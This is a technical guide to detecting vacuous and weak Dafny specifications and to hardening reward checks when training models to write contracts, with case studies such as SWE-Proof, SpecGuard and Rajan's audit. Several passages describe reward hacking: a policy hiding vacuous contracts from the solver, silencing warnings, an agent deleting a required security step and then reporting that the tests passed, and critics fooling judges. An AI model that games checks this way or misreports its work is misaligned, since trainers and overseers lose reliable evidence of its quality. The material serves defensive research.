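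### Removing clauses that no requirement supports

A reviewer can also work clause by clause:

1. List the requirements in the request, including any decisions about ambiguities.
2. Match each postcondition to the requirement that calls for it.
3. Remove postconditions with no match, and calculate the strength score afterwards so that they earn nothing.
4. Verify the callers again. If a proof fails, find out whether the caller needs the removed guarantee or only happened to use it.

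For Find, step 3 removes the clause about earlier positions, but would keep it if the request were for the first occurrence. Preconditions need separate treatment because removing one makes the contract stricter.

This method takes a person's time for every clause, and a model that does the matching instead can invent a justification for almost anything. The method also tends to remove requirements that people take for granted. Someone asking for a sorted list may not mention that the result must contain the same elements, but without that clause a program could return an empty list. The reviewer should write down these requirements before deleting anything.

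### Trying to rebuild the code

An auditor can check for leakage by giving the contract, without the request, to a model that has not seen the code and asking it for a program. If the program reproduces the original algorithm when other approaches were available, that suggests leakage. A correct program alone is not a bad sign. Zeng and colleagues treat it as evidence of quality, since their strong specifications contain enough detail for Claude-4 to write a correct program from them.

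A mechanical version of this check takes less work. Whenever the contract states that the result equals some expression, the check uses that expression as the entire method body and runs the verifier. If verification passes, the contract contains its own solution. This would catch the farm-area and tournament contracts, but not a contract that describes an algorithm in logical clauses.

Both versions raise false alarms on simple tasks. The obvious contract for adding two integers contains the solution, so Thakur and colleagues disguised it by requiring that the result minus both inputs equal zero. This makes the solution harder to copy but doesn't make the contract more faithful. Some contracts can't be disguised. The researchers left out the MD5 checksum, a fixed procedure for computing a short code from a file, partly because its specification has to describe the exact computation.

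### When an exact contract is right

For MD5, the user also wants a specification of full strength, because any other output is wrong. The same is true of file formats, network protocols and replacements for old code whose outputs must not change. Even a contract that contains an algorithm can be useful in these cases. Proving that a fast program matches a slow, simple definition is worthwhile if a person can easily check the definition, although a policy learns little from the task if it can call the slow version.

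Callers may also need the strict contract. Under the faithful contract for Find, a caller that searches the same array twice cannot prove that it gets the same position both times. If the caller's correctness depends on that, the request should include a rule for choosing the position, which makes the strict contract the faithful one. The trainer should decide whether callers need such a rule before training starts, because afterwards it is hard to tell a guarantee that callers needed from one that the policy added for the reward.

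## Automatic checks for vacuous and weak specifications

A solver can find many vacuous and weak contracts without a reference specification, tests or a reviewer, because it needs only the contract to calculate how much the contract rules out. Some of its findings need further review because it can't determine which outputs the user wanted to rule out.

### Five questions for a solver

The table shows five checks on a weak contract for Max, ordered roughly from least to most effort. The contract has no precondition, and its only postcondition is that no element exceeds the result. In the last row, C is the clause under test and Rest stands for the other postconditions.

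| Question | Formula | Worrying answer | Weak contract for Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can any input satisfy the precondition? | ∃x. Pre(x) | No | Yes, every array does |
| Does the precondition alone imply the postcondition, for every output? | ∀x, y. Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y) | Yes | No, it rejects 3 for [3,1,4,1,5] |
| Does one constant output satisfy the contract for all inputs? | ∃c. ∀x. Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, c) | Yes | No, some array has an element above c |
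| Does the contract accept two different outputs for one input? | ∃x, y₁, y₂. Pre(x) ∧ Post(x, y₁) ∧ Post(x, y₂) ∧ y₁ ≠ y₂ | Often yes | Yes, it accepts 5 and 100 for [3,1,4,1,5] |
| Does removing a clause change anything? | ∃x, y. Pre(x) ∧ Rest(x, y) ∧ ¬C(x, y) | No | Yes, without its only clause it accepts everything |

The first two questions detect vacuous contracts. To check the second in Dafny, the trainer can write a lemma with an empty body that assumes the precondition and has the postcondition, for an arbitrary output, as its conclusion. If the lemma verifies, the contract is vacuous. The precondition check should come first, because the two-output query returns "no" for `requires false`, which makes that contract look as if it fixes the output exactly. The query also returns "no" for `ensures false`, so a "no" is weak evidence that a contract fixes the output until some code has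 verified against that contract.

The constant-output check is hard to do with a solver, which would have to find one value that satisfies the specification for every input. Trying a few likely values is easier. The trainer replaces the method body with `m := 0;`, or with a statement that returns `false` or an empty list, and runs the verifier. This would have caught the cowbell contract in Tan's first run and Lahiri's contract for common elements, which an empty list satisfies.

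Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, measured how many weak contracts such a simple test catches. Their tool tries to prove that a Dafny contract is either strong, meaning that it allows exactly one output per input, or weak. In a sample of 491 methods from VeriEquivBench, 431 had weak contracts, and bodies that return default values exposed about 69% of those. The benchmark labelled one contract strong even though it required only a non-negative result for the minimum number of rungs to add to a ladder. With a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original code returns 462, but a body that always returns 0 also verifies. Weak contracts are unusually common in this benchmark because its creators asked a model for a weak version of each specification as well as a strong one.

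For the two-output query, the same tool generates a *harness*, a small method that calls the original twice on the same input and asserts that the results are equal. Dafny uses only the contract at each call, so it can prove the results equal only if the contract determines the output. Zeng and colleagues' check instead compares the result of one real call with an arbitrary value, so Dafny can't use facts that come with a returned value, such as that an array already exists in memory. On the same collection, their check proved 453 contracts strong and the harness proved 515.

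A specification can be strong even if its harness fails to verify. The collection contained 587 strong contracts, and for the other 72 Dafny needed additional proof steps. One typical contract fixed the length of a list and every element in it, but Dafny did not prove that two such lists were equal until someone added the intermediate steps. The added proofs had a median length of 32 lines, and 59 of the 72 needed a recursive lemma. The failed attempts took a median of 3.7 seconds, so a longer time limit probably wouldn't have helped.

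The trainer needs a concrete input and two outputs to confirm a weakness. Solvers tend to return the simplest example, which for the weak Max contract may well be the empty array with results 0 and 1. Adding `a.Length > 0` to the query steers the solver towards more informative cases, such as [3,1,4,1,5].

The clause-removal check catches padding, such as the clause `-1.111 == -1.111` that Yan and colleagues' model produced. In the full contract for Max, all three clauses matter. If someone added a clause stating that the result is at least `a[0]` whenever the array is non-empty, the check would flag it as redundant, because the last postcondition already implies it. A redundant clause does no harm and may help a caller's proof, so the trainer should neither reward nor penalise it.

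Preconditions need a different version of this check, in which the trainer deletes a precondition and verifies the code again. If Max still verifies without `requires a.Length > 0`, the precondition excluded the empty array for no reason. But if the policy also writes the code, it can pass this check by writing code that needs a narrow precondition. For example, the body `m := a[0];` verifies with `requires a.Length == 1` and fails without it.

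### When two outputs are both acceptable

The two-output query also flags good contracts, such as the faithful contract for Find, which accepts both 0 and 2 for [7,3,7]. Requests for any shortest route or any valid timetable can also have more than one correct answer, so a trainer should not penalise every "yes".

The answer is still useful because it comes with an example. Checking whether the request allows both outputs is much easier than judging the whole contract. The request for Find allows both, but the request for Max doesn't, because 100 isn't in the array.

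When a request leaves the output partly open in a predictable way, the trainer can replace y₁ ≠ y₂ in the query with "y₁ and y₂ differ in a way that matters". For a method that returns a collection in any order, the query would compare how often each element occurs and ignore positions. For Find, it would compare `a[y₁]` with `a[y₂]`, and the faithful contract would then pass. The trainer has to choose this comparison for each task before training, and the policy must not be able to change it.

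A "no" isn't proof of faithfulness either, since an exact contract can describe the wrong task.

### Mutation testing

In mutation testing, the trainer checks a contract for weakness by making a small change to the implementation and verifying the result, called a *mutant*, against the unchanged contract. A mutant is *killed* if verification fails and *survives* if it succeeds. The *kill rate* is the share of mutants killed.

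A mutant of Max that adds 1 to `m` after the loop returns 6 for [3,1,4,1,5]. It survives under the weak contract, but the full contract kills it because 6 is not in the array.

Another mutant changes `a[i] > m` to `a[i] >= m`. The method now sometimes overwrites the maximum with an equal number but always returns the same result as the original, so the mutant survives even under the full contract. No faithful contract can kill such an *equivalent mutant*, so a kill rate below 100% doesn't always mean the contract is weak.

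Kill rates can also overstate how strong a contract is. For example, a mutant might store `a[i] + 1` in `m` inside the loop. The weak contract allows the resulting output, but verification fails because the invariant `m in a[..]` no longer holds. The mutant counts as killed even though it violated a proof annotation, not the contract. Replacing the whole body, as in the constant-output check, avoids this problem because it also removes the old invariants.

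Silva, Amaral and colleagues found that kill rates alone were poor at distinguishing strong contracts from weak ones on 324 methods that their tool could not settle in other ways. Equivalent mutants kept 61 of the 72 strong contracts below 100%, while 21 of the 252 weak ones reached 100%. Counting a contract as strong only if it reached 100% was barely better than guessing. A cut-off of 83% worked much better, but they could find it only by using the correct answers for those same methods. These were the hardest cases in the collection, so kill rates probably do better on ordinary contracts.

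The tool therefore runs every surviving mutant alongside the original on up to 200 inputs that satisfy the precondition. Any difference in their outputs proves that the contract is weak, because both programs were verified against it. Anyone can recheck this evidence with Dafny. The search found such a difference for 3,055 of the 3,323 weak contracts in the collection.

This kind of evidence also exposed bad labels. Of 359 single-method VeriEquivBench contracts labelled strong, 252 were weak. In Dafny-Synthesis, where people had assigned the labels, the tool found 19 more among 218 methods. Verified systems can have weak specifications too. Researchers had earlier disabled the code that discards duplicate requests in IronFleet, a verified distributed system, and the system still verified because its specification didn't require each request to run exactly once.

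### From model checking to Dafny's warnings

Vacuous proofs were a known problem in *model checking* long before anyone trained models to write contracts. A model checker tests whether every possible run of a system satisfies a rule about its behaviour over time. One common rule is that every request is eventually followed by a grant. A system that never sends a request satisfies this rule vacuously, though its designer probably wanted requests to be sent and granted.

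In 1997, Beer and colleagues published a method for detecting such cases in a restricted class of rules. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, extended the idea to the much broader logic CTL*. Both methods also look for an "interesting witness", a run that satisfies the rule and contains a request. Ben-David and Kupferman explain in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that most vacuity algorithms change part of the specification and check whether the change has any effect. The clause-removal check does the same. Ben-David and Kupferman also note that users find some vacuity reports highly informative and others meaningless.

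The idea of *coverage* comes from changing the system instead of the specification. A part of a program is covered if some change to it could make verification fail. Early coverage tools mutated the program and repeated the proof after every change. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) describes a method that takes less computation and is now built into Dafny. When the solver finishes a proof, it can list a set of facts that were enough to complete it, known as an *unsatisfiable core*, so the proof did not need anything outside that set.

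Dafny's reference manual documents two warnings based on this method, and both are off unless the user asks for them:

- `--warn-contradictory-assumptions` reports anything that Dafny proved from contradictory assumptions. It can expose `requires false` and longer preconditions that no input satisfies.
- `--warn-redundant-assumptions` reports preconditions and assertions that no proof needed.

Another option, `--verification-coverage-report`, highlights which parts of the source the proof used. The attribute `{:contradiction}` silences the first warning for an assertion in a deliberate proof by contradiction. A trainer should remove this attribute from submissions before running the check, because the policy could otherwise use it to silence the warning.

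The warnings miss some cases because the core may include facts the proof doesn't need. For example, with `requires a.Length > 0` on Max, Dafny might use the precondition to show that `a[0]` exists, although the `if` statement already guarantees it. Deleting the precondition and verifying again is a clearer test of whether it is needed. Dafny's 2023 announcement of the feature acknowledges that it can miss both contradictions and unneeded assumptions.

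A weak contract can still have full coverage. The weak contract for Max needs the assignment inside the loop, so that line counts as covered, yet the contract still allows 100. In *ProofPulse*, Silva, Martins and Mendes (2026) built a classifier on Dafny's coverage data and compared its results with human labels. It flagged 13 of 34 weak postconditions and none of the strong ones. On DafnyCert's larger collection, which contains many very weak contracts, the same classifier flagged 2,873 of 3,323 weak contracts but also 167 of 587 strong ones. Some of these false alarms may come from `forall` clauses, which Dafny's coverage data always marks as unused.

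### Banned phrases and semantic checks

The simplest defence against vacuous contracts is to search the text for them. Huang and colleagues, for example, give no reward to answers with clauses such as `ensures true` or `requires false`.

A phrase list recognises only the wording its author expected. These clauses allow just as much as `ensures true`:

```
ensures m == m
ensures a.Length >= 0
ensures m < 0 || m >= 0
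```

The second query in the table catches all three because it checks the postcondition's meaning. The precondition query likewise treats `requires a.Length < 0` as equivalent to `requires false`. Semantic checks also avoid penalising harmless text. If a policy wrote all three good postconditions for Max and then added `ensures true`, a phrase filter would give the answer no reward. The vacuity query would pass it, and the clause-removal check would identify the extra line.

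A search for banned phrases can't detect a missing postcondition, and this failure can be very common. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier pipeline that uses Dafny as an intermediate step in generating Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples on the HumanEval benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted samples had no `ensures` clause, largely because the example in the prompt had none.

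Vempaty and colleagues propose a filter that takes under 10 milliseconds and requires at least one `ensures` clause to mention a predicate or function from a separate specification file. The filter finds missing contracts and those that ignore the intended specification, but it also rejects good postconditions written directly in the method and accepts a named predicate defined as `true`. In one of their examples, a predicate called `MaxCorrect` requires only a non-negative result, so a method that returns 0 for [5,3,7] passes. The vacuity query catches the predicate defined as `true`, and the constant-output check catches `MaxCorrect`.

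Text filters are still worth running first because they take almost no compute. They should reject only specifications that are certainly wrong and leave the rest to the solver.

### When the solver answers "unknown"

Z3, Dafny's default solver, may run out of time or return "unknown" even when a proof exists, because it uses incomplete search methods and some randomness. If the trainer treats every contract as sound until the solver proves it vacuous, the policy can be rewarded for writing vacuous contracts that are too hard for the solver to check.

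Suppose the policy defines a recursive function `Sum(n)` that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, and writes this contract for Max:

```
ensures 2 * Sum(a.Length) == a.Length * (a.Length + 1)
```

The equation is true for every array and doesn't mention the result, so the contract is vacuous. Proving the equation requires induction, but the policy can include a lemma with that proof and call it from the method body, and the program then verifies. The separate vacuity query doesn't include the lemma, so the solver will probably return "unknown". The policy could come across such a contract by chance.

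An obscure precondition can also hide a weak postcondition from automatic checks by making valid inputs hard to find. DafnyCert failed to expose 268 weak contracts automatically, and for 107 of them it could not find any valid input to test.

A trainer can remove most of this incentive with the following rules:

1. **Require a concrete example for a pass.** One stored input that satisfies the precondition answers the first question, and one input-output pair that the contract rejects answers the second. The `Sum` contract rejects nothing, so it never passes.
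2. **Limit the solver's work, not its time.** A limit in seconds gives different results on a busy machine. Z3 can count its own steps instead, and Silva, Amaral and colleagues use the same step limit for every proof check. The trainer should also fix the solver's version and random seed.
3. **Retry with more help.** Split the query into smaller parts, try another seed, and add any lemmas from the submission that have already verified without assumptions.
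4. **If the answer is still "unknown", withhold the quality payment.** Leaving the answer out of the group is not neutral. A vacuous contract would normally score below the group's mean and become less likely, so being left out is an improvement for it.
5. **Don't penalise "unknown" on the two-output query.** Even a clear "yes" may be legitimate there, and many strong contracts need extra proof.

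The fourth rule will cost some good contracts their payment, so the trainer should record how often it applies and read a sample.

The checker needs testing before training starts. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested reward programs for mathematics, code and software-tool calls by feeding them deliberately wrong answers. One validator accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it had failed to parse any of them. A vacuity check that returns "unknown" on every contract would also record no misses. The trainer should run the check on contracts known to be vacuous, including disguised ones like the `Sum` example, and report the share of "unknown" answers alongside the share of misses. Small holes matter because, in every trial, random search took at most four tries to find a wrong answer that Ray's deliberately faulty mathematics and tool-call checkers accepted.

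### What to run on every sample

The choice of checks depends largely on how long they take to run. DafnyCert's median time was 2.6 seconds for a contract that it proved strong and 35 seconds for one that it proved weak. Suppose a training step produces 1,024 contracts, eight for each of 128 tasks. At those speeds, running the harness on the whole batch would take about 44 minutes of processor time, or under 4 minutes on 12 parallel processes. A mutation search would take about 10 hours, or 50 minutes with the same 12 processes, and longer if it finds nothing.

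| Check | When to run it | What to do with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Text filter, including missing postconditions | Every sample | Reject clear cases |
| Precondition and vacuity queries | Every sample | Give no quality payment without a concrete example |
| Constant output, using a few default values | Every sample that verifies | Give no quality payment, except on tasks whose answer really is constant |
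| Clause removal | Every sample if the reward counts clauses, otherwise checkpoints | Ignore redundant clauses when scoring |
| Two-output query | Every sample if the request fixes the output, otherwise checkpoints | Compare both outputs with the request |
| Mutation testing | A fixed set of tasks at each checkpoint | Read the surviving mutants whose outputs differ |
| Dafny's coverage warnings | Checkpoints | Send them to a reviewer |

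Coverage warnings should be collected at checkpoints, because collecting coverage data can slow proofs down or make them fail. Tomb and Joshi measured this effect on large Dafny projects. Across four of them, collecting coverage barely changed the median solver query time, but a few slow queries raised the mean by 20% to 73%. When they ran two projects five times with small random changes, collecting coverage raised the number of failed proofs from 18 to 85 in one and from 13 to 42 in the other. A trainer should therefore verify each sample normally to decide its reward, and collect coverage in a separate run.

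## Critics that try to break a specification

The solver checks in the previous section are the same for every contract. A *critic* is a model or program that reads a particular contract, usually together with the request, and searches for a fault in it. Unlike mutation testing, a critic can target a requirement that the contract seems to have missed.

A critic can show that a contract is too weak by building a wrong program that still verifies. It can show that a contract is too strong by finding correct behaviour that the contract rejects. The weak contract for Max and the strict contract for Find give an example of each:

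| Fault | What the critic submits | What a machine can confirm | What depends on the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | A method for Max that returns the sum of the array | The method verifies, and returns 14 for [3,1,4,1,5] | 14 is a wrong answer |
| Too strong | Position 2 as the result of Find for [7,3,7] and 7 | The contract rejects position 2 | Position 2 is a right answer |

To show that a contract is too strong, the critic should submit an input and an output rather than a whole program, because a program's proof may fail for other reasons.

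Other critics return only an opinion or a score, as Claude did in Tan's filter for Dafny tasks. A policy can influence such a critic through anything the critic reads, such as a comment arguing that the contract covers every case. A critic that has to produce a counterexample is harder to fool, because a comment can't change whether the sum program verifies. The last column of the table can still be wrong, so the trainer needs trusted tests, a reference solution or a person to check it.

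A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The contract may be good, or the critic may have missed a gap, or it may have found a program that exposes one but been unable to prove that the program meets the contract.

Critics of this kind predate the current benchmarks. AlphaVerus, which Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck released in 2024 and presented at ICML in 2025, translates programs into verified Verus code. It learns from its own output, so one weak specification that gets through can lead to many more. Its critique stage included a model that looked for trivial programs satisfying a specification.

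### How SWE-Proof attacks its own specifications

The most thorough published use of critics is in *SWE-Proof*, from September 2026. It starts from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in open-source Python projects, each with the developers' fix and a set of hidden tests. For every issue, an agent that can see the fix and the tests writes a specification, a reference implementation in the verifier's language, and a version that still has the bug. The agent does this separately for three verifiers: Nagini, which checks annotated Python; Velvet, a small programming language inside Lean; and Lean itself. *Axioms*, statements that the proof may assume, summarise the functions that the fix calls but doesn't change.

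An issue enters the benchmark only after passing a series of gates. Some are mechanical:

- The reference implementation must verify, and the version with the bug must fail.
- The verifier must reject at least 80% of the mutants of the reference implementation. Over the whole collection it rejected 99.2%.
- The files must contain no unfinished proofs or other ways around the verifier.
- The developers' fix must pass the hidden tests in the benchmark's official environment.

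The adversarial gates use models that try to refute the result. One looks for inputs on which a real function violates its axiom. Another writes incorrect programs that might pass verification, and a third describes situations in which the contract and the issue conflict. Others look for steps where the reference implementation differs from the real patch, or try to reconstruct the fix from the specification alone. The pipeline also runs the reference implementation against the patched Python function on at least 100,000 generated inputs.

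The attacking models have no access to the developers' fix. If there is something to run, the result of running it decides the outcome, rather than the models' output. A successful attack sends the specification back for revision and becomes part of a permanent test suite. The suites, including an extension to larger tasks, contain 23,482 programs, each labelled with the verdict it must receive. Running them all took 87 hours of prover time, ten times as long as verifying the specifications.

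By the end, the attackers found almost no flaws. The attacker that compared contracts with issues found none in the 3,002 specifications it examined. Earlier successful attacks had already led to revisions, so a low rate is unsurprising, but a weak attacker would also have found few flaws.

### Twenty attacks on a one-line fix

One of the issues concerns Django, a web framework. After deleting a database record, Django clears the record's identifier in memory, but a shortcut for simple deletions skipped this step. The fix adds one line.

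An early Nagini contract for the fix accepted two wrong programs. Both read counts held by the database instead of using the deletion's own result. Reading those counts would take an extra query in the real system. The benchmark's revised contract gives the code no permission to read them, rather than adding a postcondition against each program, so it also rules out other programs of the same kind.

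A critic then submitted 20 programs against the new contract. Eighteen failed, one could not be translated for the solver, and one verified. The program that verified cleared the identifier before the deletion and restored it if the database rejected the deletion. When the creators turned it into a Django patch, it passed all the hidden tests, so they treated it as a correct alternative and left the contract unchanged.

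This extra step matters because many of the programs a critic writes to try to break a contract will be correct. But hidden tests can misjudge programs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) lists the same Django task among those whose tests accept a deliberately wrong patch, and its repair procedure found no test that would block it.

The creators also checked that the contract was not rejecting programs for a trivial reason or accepting them vacuously. They inserted a false assertion just before the reference implementation's return statement and confirmed that verification failed. Success would have meant that the precondition was impossible to satisfy or the return was unreachable.

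### What a correct specification was worth

The creators then tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the 500 issues. The table shows how often its patches passed the hidden tests and gives a range where the three verifiers' results differ.

| What the agent received | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| The issue and the repository | 85.0% |
| A verifier as well, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
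| The names of the functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A correct specification and a verifier | 94.0–96.2% |

The agent did no better when it wrote its own specification, but a correct one raised the average from 85.0% to 95.1%. Part of that gain comes from the specification showing the agent where to edit. The size of that part is unclear, because agents told only the location scored 88.2% in the main results but averaged 92.3% over four runs in the appendix. The rest of the specification therefore adds between 4 and 7 percentage points.

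In a few dozen cases, the specification also had to include details that the issue left out or got wrong. One issue for scikit-learn, a machine learning library, suggested capping a threshold at 1, but the developers set it to infinity. The specification includes that value, so an agent that reads it learns the answer.

The benefit didn't carry over to SWE-bench Pro, where the fixes are about ten times larger. On 242 of its tasks, Opus resolved 61.2% unaided, 55.8–59.9% with a correct specification and about 50% when it wrote its own. The suggested explanation is that a specification of the core behaviour draws the agent's attention away from the rest of a large change.

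### What the audit found, and out of how many

In a separate setting, Opus received only the issue and the repository, and wrote both a specification and an implementation that satisfies it. Three model judges assessed five properties of each specification, which passed if a majority accepted all five. The pass rate was 46.0% with Nagini, 60.0% with Velvet and 61.4% with Lean, an average of 56%. Proof success was almost no guide to the quality of a specification. In each of four Nagini runs, at least 499 of the 500 implementations verified against their specifications, but about half of those specifications failed the judges' audit.

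The most common fault by far was leaving part of the required behaviour unspecified, which the judges found in 42.5% of specifications. (*SWE-Proof* uses "faithful" to mean only that a specification avoids this fault.) In one Django issue, a date field crashed when someone entered an enormous year. Opus wrote a contract that let the code return either a date or a fallback value. The developers' fix returns the text "0-0-0" when the number is too large and a different text for an ordinary invalid date. The contract does not distinguish these two cases, and all three judges rejected it.

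Those judges could see the developers' fix and the names of the hidden tests, which the agent could not. They were told to accept a specification that differed from the reference if it gave the same guarantee. Some specifications may still have failed for omitting a choice that the issue left open, so 56% probably somewhat underestimates how well Opus formalises what it is told.

*SWE-Proof* also reports that 92% of specifications failed the audit on unresolved issues and 51% on resolved ones. No mixture of these groups gives a pass rate of 56%, because the figures describe different specifications. They come from a second audit, by a stronger judge, of specifications that Opus wrote along with a patch. About 85% of those issues were resolved, so the overall failure rate was

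0.85 × 50.5% + 0.15 × 92.3% ≈ 57%

which leaves a pass rate of about 43%. The difference between 43% and 56% could come from the stronger judge or from the extra work of writing a patch.

Another of the paper's percentages has the wrong denominator. A critic searched for inputs on which patches that had passed the hidden tests behaved differently from the developers' fix, and this lowered the share of issues with an acceptable patch from 85.0% to 58.2%. The paper calls this 26.8-point drop 26.8% of the passing patches, but it is 31.5% of them. Some of these rejections may be false alarms, because the critic's test had to pass on the developers' fix and fail on the agent's patch. A correct patch can fail such a test by making a different choice that the issue allows, as a search from the right does for Find. The procedure is supposed to discard tests of behaviour that the task doesn't require,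 but deciding which tests to discard again takes judgement.

### What validates the auditors

The judges mostly agreed. Their agreement on whether a specification left out required behaviour was 0.77 by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the second audit it was 0.86. Nearly every judge in the first audit also ran the verifier or tested an axiom before voting. But three copies of a model can agree because they make the same mistake, and running the verifier can't establish what an issue requires.

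Better evidence comes from comparing the judges' verdicts with whether the agent's patch worked, which the judges did not know. In the second audit's Nagini runs, 22.3% of issues remained unresolved when the specification failed the audit, compared with 2.1% when it passed, so the judges were evidently detecting something real.

The link may partly reflect how hard the issue was, since a difficult issue makes both the specification and the patch more likely to be wrong. It also isn't clear whether the second set of judges saw the developers' fix, as the first set did. If they did, they would reject a specification for missing the same unstated detail that made the patch fail. Neither the agreement nor the link gives the auditors' error rate. Measuring it would require running the auditors on contracts that people had already graded.

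### Proving that a task contradicts its tests

*SPECGUARD* (Biyani and Dvijotham, October 2026) applies a critic to tests instead of contracts. It looks for coding tasks where no program can satisfy both the description and the tests. In one such task, which had a corrupted test, an agent deleted a security step that the description required, then reported that all the tests passed.

SpecGuard works in three steps:

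1. One agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes an executable specification in Lean.
2. A second agent translates the tests into Lean without correcting them.
3. A third connects the two. If the specification's output differs from what a test demands, Lean checks the calculation and issues a certificate of the conflict.

The researchers altered the tests of SWE-bench tasks so that they contradicted the descriptions, then compared SpecGuard with a judge that read everything and voted five times. The results with GPT-5.6 Sol were:

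| | SpecGuard | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts wrongly cleared | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Conflicts left undecided | 34.9% | 0% |
| Conflicts detected | about 57% | about 60% |
| Sound tasks wrongly flagged | 6.0% | 2.3% |

Biyani and Dvijotham emphasise that SpecGuard misses far fewer conflicts than the judge, but it does so by answering "inconclusive" in over a third of cases, and it detects slightly fewer conflicts. Its main advantage is a certificate that anyone can recheck, which it produced for 51.1% of the altered tasks. With Claude Fable 5, it detected 72.8% of the conflicts. Of 22 conflicts that arose naturally in public repositories, it reported nine and certified eight.

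A certificate covers only the Lean versions of the description and the tests. When the researchers examined 60 certificates by hand, they judged that 52 were faithful to the original task and the other eight proved something else. The executable specification also returns only one output for each input, so if a description allows several answers, as the request for Find does, Lean can certify a "conflict" with a test that expects a different one. A trainer who uses SpecGuard on such tasks should therefore have a person confirm that the description rules out the answer in the test.

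### Running the evidence instead of judging it

In Rajan's June 2026 audit, Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write incorrect patches that would pass a project's tests, and Rajan then ran the tests on each patch. At least one patch passed on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and on 4 of 16 from R2E-Gym, a collection used for training. Running the tests confirms that they accept these patches, but Rajan's criterion doesn't require separate confirmation that each patch is wrong, so a few may be harmless variations.

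Rajan then had a model write new tests to block the bad patches on 11 tasks, and used a model judge to assess whether each test would work. The judge classified 10 of the 11 tasks as repaired. When Rajan ran eight of the approved tests, six failed on the correct solution and only one worked as intended. One of the six expected a function that encodes HTML to decode it. The judge had read the tests and given sensible reasoning about what they were meant to check, but missed that they were wrong.

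As a remedy, Rajan ran each new test on the correct solution before showing it to the judge. This check rejected 65 of 105 tests and cut the number of repaired tasks from ten to three. Letting the model try again after a rejection raised that number to nine, whether the prompt asked for a new approach or just for more tests. The judge still decided whether a test would catch the bad patch, although running the test on that patch would have shown this directly.

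The weak tests may also have inflated published results. Across 134 model submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the success rate averaged 14 points higher on the 14 exploitable tasks than on the other 35, after Rajan adjusted for developers' difficulty ratings. The confidence interval, from 11.8 to 16.5 points, is too narrow because all the submissions covered the same 49 tasks. The exploitable tasks may instead have been easier in ways the ratings missed.

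### What happens when the critic is trained

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to solve competition mathematics problems and, in a separate role, to write short criticisms of those solutions. A weaker, frozen model acted as judge, reading both the solution and the criticism and voting eight times on whether the answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic's was 1 − r. The true answers were used only for evaluation.

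Without the critic, the solver learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge remained about as reliable as before for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without it, while training on the true answers gave 77.3%. The stability matters more in practice, because a trainer without the true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't tell when to stop.

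The result depended on keeping the criticisms short. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also ruled out detailed explanations. Kenton and colleagues think such training will probably produce a critic that fools the judge by default. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

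A critic of contracts can avoid much of this problem. If it is rewarded only when a program verifies but fails a trusted test, a longer argument does not increase its reward. The problem returns when no trusted test covers the disputed behaviour and a model has to decide what the request meant.

### Choosing a critic and paying it

The first choice is whether the critic should be the same model as the policy. The same model with a fresh context already helps, as Sion and April found, but the date-field example shows its limits. In two independent runs, Opus misread the issue the same way, treating the overflow like any other invalid date, so a third copy given only the issue might well have approved the contract. A model from another family is worth trying if it is about as capable, though it can also misread the issue this way. Giving the critic the hidden tests or a reference fix probably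 helps more, provided the policy never sees the critic's comments on them.

A fixed critic is the simpler starting point, because the trainer can measure what it catches before the run and compare later results with that baseline. But it keeps missing the same kinds of fault, so a policy has time to find them. A trained critic can learn to catch new kinds of fault as the policy produces them, but only if its reward depends on real faults. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the true answers as labels and found that it learned slowly.

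More attempts by a critic catch more faults but also raise more false alarms. If each attempt finds a fault with probability q, at least one of k attempts finds it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With q = 10%, twenty attempts find 88% of faults. But if each attempt also raises a false alarm on 2% of good contracts, and one alarm is enough to reject a contract, twenty attempts reject 33% of the good ones. Majority voting prevents this when the critic gives opinions, but it is the wrong rule for counterexamples, because one confirmed wrong program proves the fault even if the other nineteen attempts find nothing.

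In Rajan's audit, one round of patches exposed 9 of the 49 tasks, and two more rounds exposed another five. But extra attempts take time. *SWE-Proof*'s attack programs took an average of 13.3 seconds each to check, so eight attacks on each of 1,024 contracts would take about 30 hours of prover time per training step. Most trainers will have to run such a critic on a sample, or only on contracts that have passed the faster checks.

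A confirmed counterexample should veto a specification, not just subtract a fixed penalty from its reward. Under SpecRL's reward, the weaker of the two contracts for Max earned 0.625 if it verified. A penalty of 0.20 would leave it with 0.425, still more than twice what the full contract earns when it compiles but its proof fails. A judge's opinion alone does not justify a veto, because the judge may be wrong. It should lead to another attempt at a counterexample or to a person's review.

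The critic's own payment should make silence the best choice when it has found nothing. The constant-sum reward in debate doesn't do this. A critic that confirms a correct solution earns close to zero, so any objection that occasionally fools the judge is worth making. Suppose instead that a confirmed fault pays 1, a refuted claim costs c, and silence pays nothing. A critic that believes its claim will hold up with probability p expects

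p − c(1 − p)

and gains by speaking only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). With c = 0.25 the threshold is 20%, and with c = 4 it is 80%. A low cost suits claims that a verifier can check in seconds. Claims that take up a reviewer's time call for a higher one.

The trainer should reward the critic only once for each distinct fault, or the critic can submit the same wrong program with different variable names. It also helps to mix in contracts with known faults, to measure how many the critic misses, and contracts known to be good, to measure how often it raises false alarms. The trainer can't learn either rate from the policy's contracts alone.

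## Held-out human specifications and withheld tests

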